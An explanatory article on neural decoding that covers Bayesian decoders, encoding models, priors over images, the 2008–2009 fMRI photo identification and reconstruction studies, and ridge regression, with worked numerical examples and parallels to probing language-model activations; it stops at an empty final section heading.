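# Decoding concepts from neural network activations with encoding models and Bayesian priors

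## What decoding a network's activations means

Neural decoding means estimating what an input was, or which properties it had, from the numbers recorded inside a network while it processed that input. Neuroscientists developed the method on brain recordings, for example to infer what photograph a person in a scanner was looking at. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. They can read the numbers inside these networks exactly but can't interpret them by eye.

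Some decoders use Bayes' rule to combine an encoding model, which predicts the activity each possible content would produce, with a prior, which gives the probability of each content before the activity is observed. In *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009) used such a decoder to reconstruct photographs from brain scans. They combined two encoding models, one of visual structure and one of meaning, with a prior over natural images.

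### Activations and distributed codes

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. For a given input, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers, using weights fixed by training. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A new input moves the point without changing the weights.

In Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model that appears in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), each of these vectors has 4,096 entries. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for every token at every layer, so decoding requires choosing a token and a layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses the vector for a single token at layer 24 of the language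 model Qwen3-8B.

For a brain, "activation" means the measured response, and the measurement is much coarser. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect measure of neural firing, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* (Huth, Lee and colleagues, 2016), each voxel measured 2.24 by 2.24 by 4.1 millimetres, and the signal took 5 to 15 seconds to rise and fall after a neural event. The researchers kept 5,000 voxels from each of seven people and took three consecutive readings per voxel, which gave a vector of 15,000 numbers for each moment of film.

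Brain scans of a person watching the same film twice differ somewhat, because breathing, arousal and heat in the scanner all affect the measurements. An artificial network run twice on the same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so "noise" there means the variation caused by everything in the input other than the concept of interest. A concept here is any property of the content that a decoder tries to read, such as "dog" or "formal tone". For example, two photographs of dogs produce different activation vectors, and a decoder for "dog" has to detect the concept in both.

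Networks usually represent concepts in a distributed code, meaning that a concept such as "dog" corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers studying brains and those studying artificial networks have both found that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to understand what a system computes. An fMRI experiment by Haxby and colleagues in 2001 gave early evidence of distributed coding in the brain. As Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) recount in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, a classifier could use activity in the ventral temporal cortex to distinguish categories of everyday objects, even after the experimenters had left out the areas specialised for particular kinds of object, such as faces.

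A unit's value to a decoder can also depend on its neighbours. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe two voxels, one carrying a signal plus noise and the other only noise. If the voxels share some of their noise, a decoder can get a cleaner signal by subtracting part of the second reading from the first, so it gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight even though that voxel carries no signal. A map of decoder weights is therefore a poor guide to where a concept is represented. Artificial networks add a complication called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

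### Encoding models and direct decoders

An encoding model predicts activations from content, such as a picture, a category or a text. A direct decoder maps activations directly to content. *The right tool for the right question* (2017) lists "forward" and "generative" as other names for encoding models, and "backward" and "discriminative" for decoding models. In work on artificial networks, the usual direct decoder is the probe, a small classifier trained on another network's activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

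An encoding model, which predicts activations from content, can be useful even when the goal is to infer content from activations. One reason, which Naselaris and colleagues point out in their 2011 review, is that Bayes' rule turns an encoding model into a decoder with little further effort, whereas the reverse conversion is hard in practice because it would require finding all the contents that evoke one specific pattern of activity. An encoding model can also predict activations for content that wasn't used to fit it.

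The drawback of Bayesian decoding is that it requires a prior. Huth and colleagues describe both what they call Bayesian decoding and direct decoding, but they used direct decoding. They wanted to decode 1,705 categories of objects and actions from films, and they had no way to estimate how often each category appears in films, alone and in combination with others.

He and colleagues warn that the terms "encoder" and "decoder" can confuse people who move between neuroscience and machine learning. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an intermediate code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Machine-learning researchers call the first half the encoder and the second half the decoder. When the input is an activation taken from another network, these labels are the opposite of the ones neuroscientists would use.

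| Direction | Neuroscience | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation to content | decoding model | encoder | activation verbalizer |
| Content to activation | encoding model | decoder | activation reconstructor |

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and people assign meanings to the entries afterwards by inspecting them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder uses an English description instead of dictionary entries. In both, the half that produces an activation is the one that resembles a neuroscientist's encoding model.

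### Bayes' rule, with a worked example

Write *c* for the content and *h* for the observed activation. Bayes' rule then reads

p(c|h) ∝ p(h|c) p(c)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each content given the activation. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, how probable this activation would be if *c* were present, and the second is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the product for every candidate and divides each by the sum of all the products, so that the posteriors add up to 1. Choosing the content with the highest posterior is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

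The likelihood comes from the encoding model, with one addition. A bare prediction is not enough; the model must also specify how widely real readings scatter around it. The common choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which Naselaris and colleagues consider generally safe for fMRI voxels. If ĥ(c) is the predicted activation, then

log p(h|c) = −½ (h − ĥ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − ĥ(c)) + constant

where Σ is a table of how much each unit's noise varies and how far the units vary together. In words, a content becomes less likely with the squared distance between what it predicts and what the experimenter observed. The prior makes no reference to the network at all. It describes how often each content occurs in the world or in the experiment, and if every content is equally common it has no effect.

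In an example with one unit and two candidate concepts, the encoding model predicts an activation of 2.0 for "dog" and 3.0 for "wolf", with noise of standard deviation 1. Dogs are nine times as common as wolves in the pictures, and the unit's measured activation is 2.8.

That reading is 0.2 away from the prediction for wolf and 0.8 away from the prediction for dog, so it favours wolf. The likelihood ratio is exp(−0.2²/2) / exp(−0.8²/2) = exp(0.30), or about 1.35. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives posterior odds of about 0.15, which raises the probability of wolf from 0.10 to about 0.13. The decoder still outputs "dog", which is correct given its prior and encoding model, because one noisy unit provides only slight evidence and wolves are rare.

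Ten units that each give only weak evidence for wolf over dog can together outweigh a prior of nine to one. Suppose all ten have the same two predictions, independent noise and the same reading of 2.8. Their likelihood ratios multiply, and ten factors of exp(0.30) make exp(3.0), about 20.1. The posterior odds of wolf become 20.1 / 9, or 2.2, and the probability of wolf rises to about 0.69. Eight such units are enough to make wolf more likely than dog.

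The posterior depends heavily on the assumption that the units' noise is independent. If every pair of units had a noise correlation of 0.5, the ten readings would provide less evidence than two independent ones, and the posterior for wolf would be only 0.16. If the units shared their noise completely, it would stay at 0.13. A decoder that wrongly assumed independence would give 0.69 in both cases. Units in one layer receive input from the same earlier layers, so the assumption needs checking.

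In this example, the Bayesian decoder has the same form as a linear probe, a weighted sum with a threshold. Each unit adds its reading minus 2.5 to the log odds for wolf, and the decoder chooses wolf once the total exceeds log 9, about 2.2. A probe trained on enough examples could learn the same rule. The two methods differ in how they handle the prior. A probe learns the class frequencies in its training set. If trained on equal numbers of dogs and wolves, it would give wolf a probability of 0.57 for a single reading of 2.8, and it would predict wolf too often where dogs are nine times as common. With an explicit prior, the user can correct for the new frequencies by changing one number.

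Neither decoder can output "fox", because it isn't one of the candidates. The posterior divides all its probability among the candidates, whatever the picture shows.

### Classes, items and reconstructions

The meaning of a decoder's success depends on how many candidates it chooses from and what kind they are. Classification, in which the candidates are a few labels, is the most restricted form of decoding. For example, a classifier trained on brain responses to houses and faces cannot distinguish responses to animals from responses to trees (*Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*).

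In identification, the decoder picks one item from a known list. The encoding model is very useful here because it can predict an activation for each item, including items not used to fit it. The decoder then picks the item whose predicted activation best matches the observed one. According to the 2011 review by Naselaris and colleagues, Kay and colleagues had by 2008 identified natural scenes from brain activity with high accuracy, even with a potential set of hundreds of millions of images.

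Reconstruction produces a replica of the content without choosing from a list of candidates. In principle, the result could be any possible image or text. Most of these are meaningless static or gibberish, so a prior that favours realistic content can greatly improve the result. The prior also makes the result harder to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that a reconstruction mixes information from the brain region with information from the prior, so good-looking detail does not prove that the region encodes that detail.

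A good score on one of these tasks does not imply a good score on another. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result by Chalnev, who trained a decoder to describe a language model's activations in words. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Yet linear probes beat the decoder at classifying the same activations. Chalnev interpreted the retrieval score as mostly confirming "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Even a false description can identify the right activation if it has some quirk that correlates with that activation.

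### Information present and information used

If a decoder works on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations vary with the content in a way that the decoder can use. This doesn't show whether the network itself uses that variation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "representation" for activity that serves to convey information to later stages, which use it to produce behaviour, and a decoder fitted by an outside observer is not one of those stages.

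A decoder may make a distinction that the network it reads from does not. Naselaris and colleagues remark that a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could probably tell faces from houses using activity in the retina, because that activity contains the whole light pattern. This would not show that the retina sorts the world into faces and houses. The classifier does the sorting, as the brain does several stages after the retina. Restricting decoders to weighted sums guards against this error, but it can also make them miss information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that such a probe cannot recover.

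A decoder can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively as one or the other, so the probe may be recognising individual words rather than their grammatical category. A higher score also doesn't show that a concept matters more. The same team decoded the speaker's identity from the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they don't conclude that the speaker shapes the activations more. The two percentages come from different tasks and have no common scale.

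A network may not need a piece of information even when it is clearly present in the activations and correctly labeled. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to complete strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations moderately well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth). Erasing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the networks' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one link that gives a closing bracket information about its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. The networks had only two layers, and further experiments suggested that the same directions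 do help to compute where that link points, so it would be too strong to call the depth signal unused. The probe's score alone did not reveal any of these effects.

A network can also rely on activations that a probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the final count, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those positions, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer. To find out which activations a network relies on, an experimenter has to change them and observe the output.

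## The 2009 decoder that combined structure, meaning and a prior

The 2009 decoder built on the identification experiment in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008). Naselaris and colleagues extended the method to reconstruction by searching a library of about six million photographs instead of a short list.

### Identifying a photograph from a list

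Both subjects in the 2008 experiment were also authors on the study. They looked at greyscale photographs of subjects such as animals, buildings, food and people. Each photograph flashed on and off for one second. Over five scanning sessions, each subject saw 1,750 photographs twice and another 120 photographs 13 times. Kay and colleagues used the responses to the 1,750 photographs to fit a separate encoding model for each voxel in V1, V2 and V3, which are early stages of visual processing in the cortex. They kept the other 120 for testing.

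The encoding models describe a photograph in terms of Gabor wavelets. A Gabor wavelet is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. It has a position, a size, an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the fineness of its stripes. A full set of these patches, covering the image at several scales, makes up a Gabor wavelet pyramid. The wavelets come in pairs whose members differ only by a quarter-cycle shift of the stripes. To get a pair's contrast energy, one usually measures how well the image matches each member, squares the two numbers and adds them. The predicted response of voxel *v* to image *c* is then

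ĥᵥ(c) = bᵥ + Σⱼ wᵥⱼ Eⱼ(c)

where Eⱼ(c) is the contrast energy of pair *j*, wᵥⱼ is the weight that the voxel gives to that pair, and bᵥ is a baseline. A voxel that responds to fine vertical detail in the lower left of the picture has large weights for the pairs with that position, orientation and frequency.

Contrast energy measures how much contrast an image patch contains, but does not distinguish light-on-dark from dark-on-light. If an image matches the two members of a pair with strengths 3 and 4, the energy is 3² + 4² = 25. In the photographic negative the strengths are −3 and −4, so the energy is still 25. The model therefore predicts the same response to a photograph and its negative. This does no harm when every candidate is an ordinary photograph, but it matters for a decoder that has to produce an image from scratch.

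To identify a test photograph, the researchers predicted the pattern of voxel responses for all 120 candidates and chose the one with the highest correlation to the measured pattern. Correlation compares only the pattern of the responses, ignoring their overall level and size. The procedure has no explicit prior, so in effect it treats the candidates as equally likely. If the noise is independent across voxels and equally large in each, and the overall level and gain of the scan are unknown, the candidate with the highest positive correlation also has the highest Gaussian likelihood.

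The accuracy that Kay and colleagues report depended on the subject and on how many viewings they averaged.

| Measured response, 120 candidates | First subject | Second subject | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 viewings | 92% (110 of 120) | 72% (86 of 120) | 0.8% |
| Single viewing | 51% | 32% | 0.8% |

The researchers estimated the best score any decoder could reach given the noise in each subject's data, and the estimates suggested that noise accounted for the difference between the two subjects' scores. The models still worked about two months after the main experiment, when the decoder used the original fits to identify 82% of 120 new photographs shown to the first subject.

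Accuracy fell gradually as the list of candidates grew. With 1,000 candidates, it was 82% for the first subject on averaged responses. The researchers extrapolated that it would stay above 10% for lists of up to about 200 billion images. They didn't test lists anywhere near that long, so the estimate reflects only how slowly accuracy fell over the range they measured.

Orientation and spatial frequency both contributed to the full Gabor model's high scores, and spatial frequency contributed more. Early visual areas form a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring pieces of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so each voxel might have registered only whether something was present in its part of the field. Kay and colleagues tested this explanation with a model that kept the location and size of the region each voxel responds to but discarded orientation and spatial frequency.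 They extrapolated that this model's accuracy would fall to 10% at a list of about 126,000 images, compared with about three billion for the full model. When the full model made mistakes, it tended to choose a photograph that looked similar to the correct one, as expected if noise made images with similar features harder to tell apart.

In all these tests, the correct photograph was on the list, which a decoder for unknown images can't rely on. Kay and colleagues named reconstruction as the remaining step and proposed using encoding models to infer the most likely image from a scan. The success of this approach would depend on how accurately the models predict brain activity. Their Gabor model predicted activity poorly in higher visual areas such as V4, so a decoder that used those areas would need a different kind of model for them.

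### Adding a model of meaning

Naselaris and colleagues used a structural encoding model for early visual areas and a semantic encoding model for anterior visual areas, which lie further forward in the brain. As in the 2008 experiment, they used 1,750 photographs to fit the models and 120 target photographs to test the decoder.

People had sorted the photographs into 23 categories, and the semantic model predicts an anterior voxel's response from the category alone. It therefore makes the same prediction for any two photographs in one category, however different their layouts. The Gabor model uses much more information about each photograph, but none about what the edges belong to, so it makes similar predictions for a row of bottles and a row of office towers if their edges fall in similar places.

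Naselaris and colleagues found that semantic category alone, given as one of 23 labels, explained much of the variance in how anterior areas responded to natural photographs. A single label leaves out nearly everything about a picture, but it predicted responses well enough to be useful.

This finding does not establish that the anterior areas represent categories as such, because categories also differ in their visual features. Photographs of streets, for example, tend to contain more long straight edges than photographs of faces. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (2015) compared three encoding models in brain areas that respond to scenes. One used semantic categories, another the amount of contrast at each scale and orientation, and the third the apparent distance to the main objects. The category model predicted responses slightly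 better than the others, but the three models mostly explained the same variance, so any of them could be a plausible account of those areas.

The ambiguity is less serious for decoding. If an anterior voxel responds to a visual feature that nearly all buildings share, its response is still evidence for a building. That evidence is misleading when the feature appears without a building, for instance if the subject sees a cardboard box with a building's proportions.

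### Multiplying the two likelihoods

Write h₁ for the measured responses in the early areas, h₂ for those in the anterior areas, and k(c) for the category of image *c*. The posterior that combines both models with a prior is

p(c | h₁, h₂) ∝ p(h₁ | c) × p(h₂ | k(c)) × p(c)

The first factor comes from the structural model, the second from the semantic model, and the third from the prior. An image scores highly only if its layout accounts for the responses in early visual areas, its category accounts for the responses in anterior visual areas, and it has nonzero probability under the prior.

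Multiplying the two likelihoods requires an assumption. In general, the probability of two sets of responses is

p(h₁, h₂ | c) = p(h₁ | c) × p(h₂ | c, h₁)

The last factor is the probability of the anterior responses given both the image and the early responses. Replacing it with p(h₂ | c) assumes conditional independence, which means that the early responses provide no further information about the anterior ones once the image is known. Replacing p(h₂ | c) with p(h₂ | k(c)) adds a second assumption, that the image affects the anterior responses only through its category.

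Conditional independence concerns only how the responses vary when the picture stays the same. If a subject sees one photograph 13 times, the early responses will be a little higher on some viewings and lower on others, and the assumption is that these fluctuations do not predict the fluctuations in the areas further forward. The two sets of responses still vary together from picture to picture, because both depend on the picture.

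This may not hold exactly in a brain. Changes in arousal or breathing can affect both regions during the same scan. Activity in the early areas also feeds into the anterior ones, so chance fluctuations may carry over. A decoder that multiplies the likelihoods anyway is overconfident, just like one that ignores correlated noise between units.

### An example with three photographs

Suppose the library contains three photographs, all equally likely under the prior. A shows a row of bottles, B a row of office towers and C a cottage. The subject is looking at a city skyline. The two encoding models give the following log-likelihoods, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit.

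| Photograph | Structural | Semantic | Sum | Posterior, structure only | Posterior, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bottles | −10 | −6 | −16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| B, office towers | −11 | −3 | −14 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| C, cottage | −14 | −3 | −17 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Based on structure alone, A is the most probable candidate. The likelihoods of B and C relative to A are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−4) = 0.02, so the posterior for A is 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.02) = 0.72. The bottles' upright shapes fit the early responses slightly better than the towers do.

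The semantic model gives B and C the same score because both are buildings, and it gives A a much lower one. Adding the log-likelihoods from the two models, which is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, gives −16 for A, −14 for B and −17 for C. Relative to B, the likelihoods of A and C are now exp(−2) = 0.14 and exp(−3) = 0.05, so B has a posterior of 1 / (1 + 0.14 + 0.05) = 0.84. Neither model ranks B first by a clear margin, but B is the only photograph that fits both sets of responses reasonably well.

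The result depends on the independence assumption. If half of the semantic evidence repeated a fluctuation already present in the early areas, a rough correction would be to halve the semantic scores, to −3, −1.5 and −1.5. B would still come first, but its posterior would drop from 0.84 to 0.60. The prior could also change the answer. With the original scores, the combined evidence favors B over A by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so A would overtake B if pictures of bottles like A were more than 7.4 times as common as pictures of towers like B.

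### Three priors over images

Naselaris and colleagues compared reconstructions under a flat prior, a simple statistical prior and a natural image prior. They tried all three with the structural model alone, then combined the natural image prior with both encoding models.

A flat prior gives every possible arrangement of pixels the same probability, so the decoder relies entirely on the encoding model. The structural model cannot distinguish between many images, such as a photograph and its negative. It also provides little information about parts of the picture to which few of the measured voxels respond. The decoder does not favour a coherent scene over a patchwork of stripes with the right contrast in the right places. At best, the reconstruction roughly shows where the strong edges were.

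The simple statistical prior favours images made from a small number of Gabor wavelets. Natural photographs tend to have this property, known as sparseness, because they contain large smooth regions and few edges. A common form for such a prior is p(c) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ |aⱼ|), where aⱼ is the strength of wavelet *j* in the image. For example, two images might fit the scan equally well, one made from a single wavelet of strength 4 and the other from four wavelets of strength 2. The squared strengths add up to 16 in both images, but the absolute strengths add up to 4 in the first and 8 in the second. The prior therefore makes the first image exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as the second.

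A sparseness prior can suppress much meaningless texture, but it describes the visual world very weakly. A few randomly placed edges are as sparse as the outline of a horse. The prior contains no information about how edges join into objects or which objects appear together, so it can't turn plausible edges into a plausible scene.

The researchers used the library as the natural image prior. In its simplest form, such a prior gives each of the *N* photographs in the library a probability of 1/*N* and every other image a probability of zero. The decoder computes the likelihood of each of the six million photographs and returns the one with the highest likelihood. Because every photograph has the same prior probability, the prior affects the result only by excluding images that aren't in the library, such as static, negatives and patchworks of stripes.

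Because of this exclusion, every output is a real photograph with sharp edges and complete objects, even if the scan was noisy. With only the structural model, however, the photograph may show the wrong kind of thing, because a large library contains many unrelated scenes with layouts similar to the target's, as in the case of the bottles and the towers. The semantic model helps the decoder choose among them.

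The library also supplies a prior over categories, so nobody has to estimate one. If 30% of its photographs show buildings and 10% show animals, the prior odds of buildings over animals are three to one. Huth and colleagues had no such frequencies for their films. However, a library's frequencies depend on where its photographs came from. The photographs in the 2008 experiment came from a commercial stock collection, a research dataset and the researchers' own albums, all of which would differ from what a person sees in daily life.

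Using the semantic model on a library requires a category label for every candidate, and six million photographs are too many to label by hand. It takes less work to rank the library with the structural model and label only a shortlist of the top-ranked photographs, but the shortlist may leave out the best overall match. In the example with three photographs, a shortlist of two would include B, but a shortlist of one would contain only the bottles.

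### How accurate the reconstructions were

Naselaris and colleagues reported that reconstructions made with both encoding models and the natural image prior accurately reflected the spatial structure of the target photographs and the category of the objects in them. They also concluded that the prior substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions.

Structure and meaning need separate scores. A structural score measures how closely the reconstruction's layout matches the target's, while a semantic score measures whether the two show the same kind of thing. If the target is a skyline, a photograph of bottles might score well on structure but fail on meaning, and a photograph of a cottage might do the opposite.

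Semantic accuracy was reportedly about 90% with two broad categories and about 40% with all 23. The 40% is arguably more impressive. If the categories were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time with two categories and about 4% with 23, so 40% is roughly nine times chance. Equal frequencies are a simplification, and always guessing the most common category could do better than 4%. Still, at 40% accuracy the decoder returns the wrong kind of scene more often than the right one, and a viewer can't tell which it is from the output alone because the errors look as sharp and realistic as the successes.

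The posterior can show how uncertain the decoder is if one looks beyond the single best photograph. If the best match in a library has a log-likelihood 5 points higher than each of 1,000 close competitors, each competitor is only exp(−5), or 0.7%, as likely as the best match, but together they are 6.7 times as likely. Assuming that all other photographs fit too badly to matter, the posterior for the best match is 1 / (1 + 6.7), or 0.13. If the best match and 900 of the competitors show buildings, the posterior for that category is 0.91. The data would then be good evidence that the subject saw a building, but poor evidence of which photograph it was.

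Some later decoders also use the images that score close to the best match. The method in *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* (2023) again predicts the brain response to every image in a library and scores each prediction with a Gaussian likelihood. It then averages the images with the highest likelihoods instead of returning only one. Averaging preserves the features these images share and blurs those that differ. The result looks less like a photograph, but the blur gives some indication of which details the scan did not determine.

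### Images outside the library

A decoder that picks its answer from a library of photographs can at best return a similar photograph when the subject looks at one that isn't in the library. This is true even with perfect encoding models and a noiseless scan, because the missing photograph has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero whatever the likelihood.

Six million photographs cover common scenes such as beaches and streets fairly well, but they can miss unusual combinations. A library might hold thousands of pictures of horses and thousands of kitchens but none of a horse in a kitchen, and the decoder cannot combine the two. Adding more photographs helps only slowly, because the number of possible images grows rapidly with image size. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰.

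You can't tell from the posterior that the right image is missing. Removing B, the best-fitting photograph, from the example above leaves sums of −16 for the bottles and −17 for the cottage. The posterior for the bottles rises from 0.11 to 0.73, although the evidence for them hasn't changed, and the decoder now gives the wrong answer.

One can guard against this by checking how well the best match fits in absolute terms. If the noise model is right and there are 100 voxels, the squared distance between the measured responses and the prediction for the true image, weighted by the noise, should be about 100, give or take 14. If the best match has a distance of 200, probably nothing in the library is close to what the subject saw. The check depends on an accurate noise model, and it can fail to detect that the true image is missing from the library if another photograph happens to produce nearly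 the same responses.

Later work relaxed the restriction by replacing the library with image generators, which can produce new images. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI* describes many recent systems that still separate structure from meaning. They decode one set of signals for layout and colour and another for semantic content, then use a generator to combine them into a single image.

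## How encoding models predict activations from content

For most encoding models, researchers describe each piece of content as a list of numbers and fit weights that turn those numbers into predicted activations. They then measure how widely the real activations scatter around the predictions, and test the model on content they didn't use to fit it.

### Features and weights

The numbers that describe the content are its features, and a set of features of one kind is a feature space. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial for fMRI researchers, uses two feature spaces for silent film clips. The first consists of labels that people chose from WordNet, a dictionary of concepts, for the objects and actions in every two seconds of film. The second is motion energy, the output of filters that resemble Gabor wavelets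 but also respond to movement.

Computing the features can involve any amount of processing, but the model usually predicts activations as a weighted sum of those features. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, justify this for the same reason that decoders are restricted to weighted sums, because a more flexible model could predict a "dog" response from raw pixels by doing the recognition itself. Since the blood-oxygen signal is slow, the model in the 2025 tutorial also includes copies of each feature delayed by a few seconds, with a separate weight fitted for each delay.

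Let *X* be a table with one row per time point and one column per feature, and let *y* be the activations of one voxel. The simplest method, ordinary least squares, chooses the weights *b* that minimise the squared error ‖y − Xb‖². This method fails when there are more weights than time points, because infinitely many choices of *b* then fit the data equally well, and most of them predict new data badly. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, a recent fMRI study, uses 1,705 semantic and 6,555 motion-energy features for films, each at five delays, which makes 41,300 weights per voxel. A scanning experiment provides only a few thousand time points.

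Ridge regression solves this by adding a penalty on large weights:

b* = argmin ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose dogs and leashes always appear together in the films, and a voxel's activation rises by 2 when they do. Weights of 1 and 1 fit this perfectly, but so do 50 and −48, which would predict an absurd rise of 50 for a dog without a leash. The sum of squared weights is 2 for the first pair and 4,804 for the second, so ridge regression penalizes the second pair far more.

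The model fits noise if λ is too small and misses real effects if it is too large. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the training data with many values of λ and keeping the value that gives the best predictions on the rest. They must split the data carefully because fMRI readings taken close together in time are similar. If they fit the model on one reading and test it on a neighbouring one, it can score well without having learned anything about the content. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for encoding models, cites work by Hadidi and colleagues in which this similarity over time produced spurious results. Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided the problem in 2022 by holding out whole scanning runs.

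### The penalty as a prior on weights

The ridge penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Assume that, before seeing any data, each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise in the voxel has variance σ². The negative logarithm of the posterior for the weights is then

‖y − Xb‖² / 2σ² + ‖b‖² / 2τ² + constant

Multiplying the negative log posterior by 2σ² and dropping constants gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance of the weights. The ridge weights are therefore the MAP estimate, the most probable set of weights given the data and the prior. Noisier voxels and feature spaces with small true weights need a stronger penalty.

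With a single feature, the ridge weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy = 20, Σx² = 10 and λ = 10, the weight is 1, half the least-squares value of 2. With 100 times as much data of the same kind, the weight would be 2,000 / 1,010, or about 1.98, so the prior has little influence once data are plentiful.

The prior on weights is separate from the prior over content, p(c). The weight prior affects only the fitting of the encoding model, whereas the decoder uses p(c) every time it decodes an activation.

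### Noise covariance and the likelihood

To use the fitted model in Bayes' rule, one also needs the noise covariance Σ. Collect the weights of all voxels in a matrix *W*, and write f(c) for the features of content *c*. The prediction is ĥ(c) = Wᵀf(c), and the residual eᵢ is the difference between the *i*th measured activation vector and its prediction. The usual estimate of the covariance and the resulting likelihood are

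Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

p(h|c) = N(h; Wᵀf(c), Σ̂)

where N is a Gaussian with the prediction as its mean. braincoder's *Tutorial*, a course for a software package that turns encoding models into decoders, has a separate lesson on this step. Anyone who only wants a map of which voxels a model predicts can skip it, since the weights for each voxel come from a separate fit. A decoder that skips it treats the voxels' noise as independent, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that nearby fMRI voxels have highly correlated noise.

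Estimating the covariance takes a lot of data because Σ has many distinct entries (125,250 for 500 voxels). If there are fewer residuals than voxels, the estimate has no inverse, which the likelihood formula requires. A common remedy is to shrink the entries for pairs of voxels towards zero, which again makes the estimate more stable but somewhat less accurate on the training data.

The residuals also contain model error, in addition to measurement noise. If a voxel responds to faces and the feature space has no feature for them, its responses to faces end up in the residuals, and Σ̂ grows as a result. This helps decoding because the decoder gives less weight to voxels that the model predicts poorly. However, the residuals should come from held-out data. Residuals on the training data are too small because the weights have fit some of the noise, so a decoder that uses them will be overconfident.

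### Testing on held-out content

The usual score for a voxel is the share of variance that the model explains in a test set:

R² = 1 − ‖y − ŷ‖² / ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. A negative score means that the predictions are worse than the mean, often because of overfitting. To find out what scores chance alone would produce, researchers shuffle the predictions many times and compute R² for each shuffle.

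No model can reach an R² of 1 on noisy data, because it makes the same prediction every time the subject sees the same clip, while the measured response varies. The noise ceiling is the highest score possible given this noise, and researchers estimate it by showing some clips repeatedly. Suppose the repeatable part of a voxel's response has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3. The ceiling for single viewings is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so a model with an R² of 0.20 explains 80% of the variance that any model could. Averaging ten viewings cuts the noise variance to 0.3 and raises the ceiling to 0.77. Scores from two experiments are therefore hard to compare without their ceilings.

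The meaning of a good score also depends on how the test content differs from the training content. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between tests on new measurements for the same stimuli, on new stimuli from the same population, and on stimuli from a different population. A model that passes only the first and easiest test may have memorised responses to particular pictures. A decoder ranking millions of unfamiliar photographs needs a model that passes at least the second.

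### What the feature space leaves out

If two contents have the same features, the encoding model predicts the same activations for both. Their likelihoods are therefore equal whatever the scan shows, and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. For example, if the features of a film clip are a list of the things and actions in it, "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" have the same features. No decoder built on these features can use the scan to tell them apart, even if the brain's responses differ sharply, because that difference counts as noise in the model. A decoder also cannot recover a feature whose weight is zero in every voxel.

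A good prediction doesn't prove that the brain area encodes the chosen features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistake of assuming it does the "feature fallacy", a term they take from Diedrichsen. Suppose we replace the features "dog" and "wolf" with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Any weighted sum of the old features is also a weighted sum of the new ones, and ridge regression makes identical predictions from either pair. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the area represents dogs and wolves, or canines in general plus a contrast between the two.

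### Separating structure from meaning

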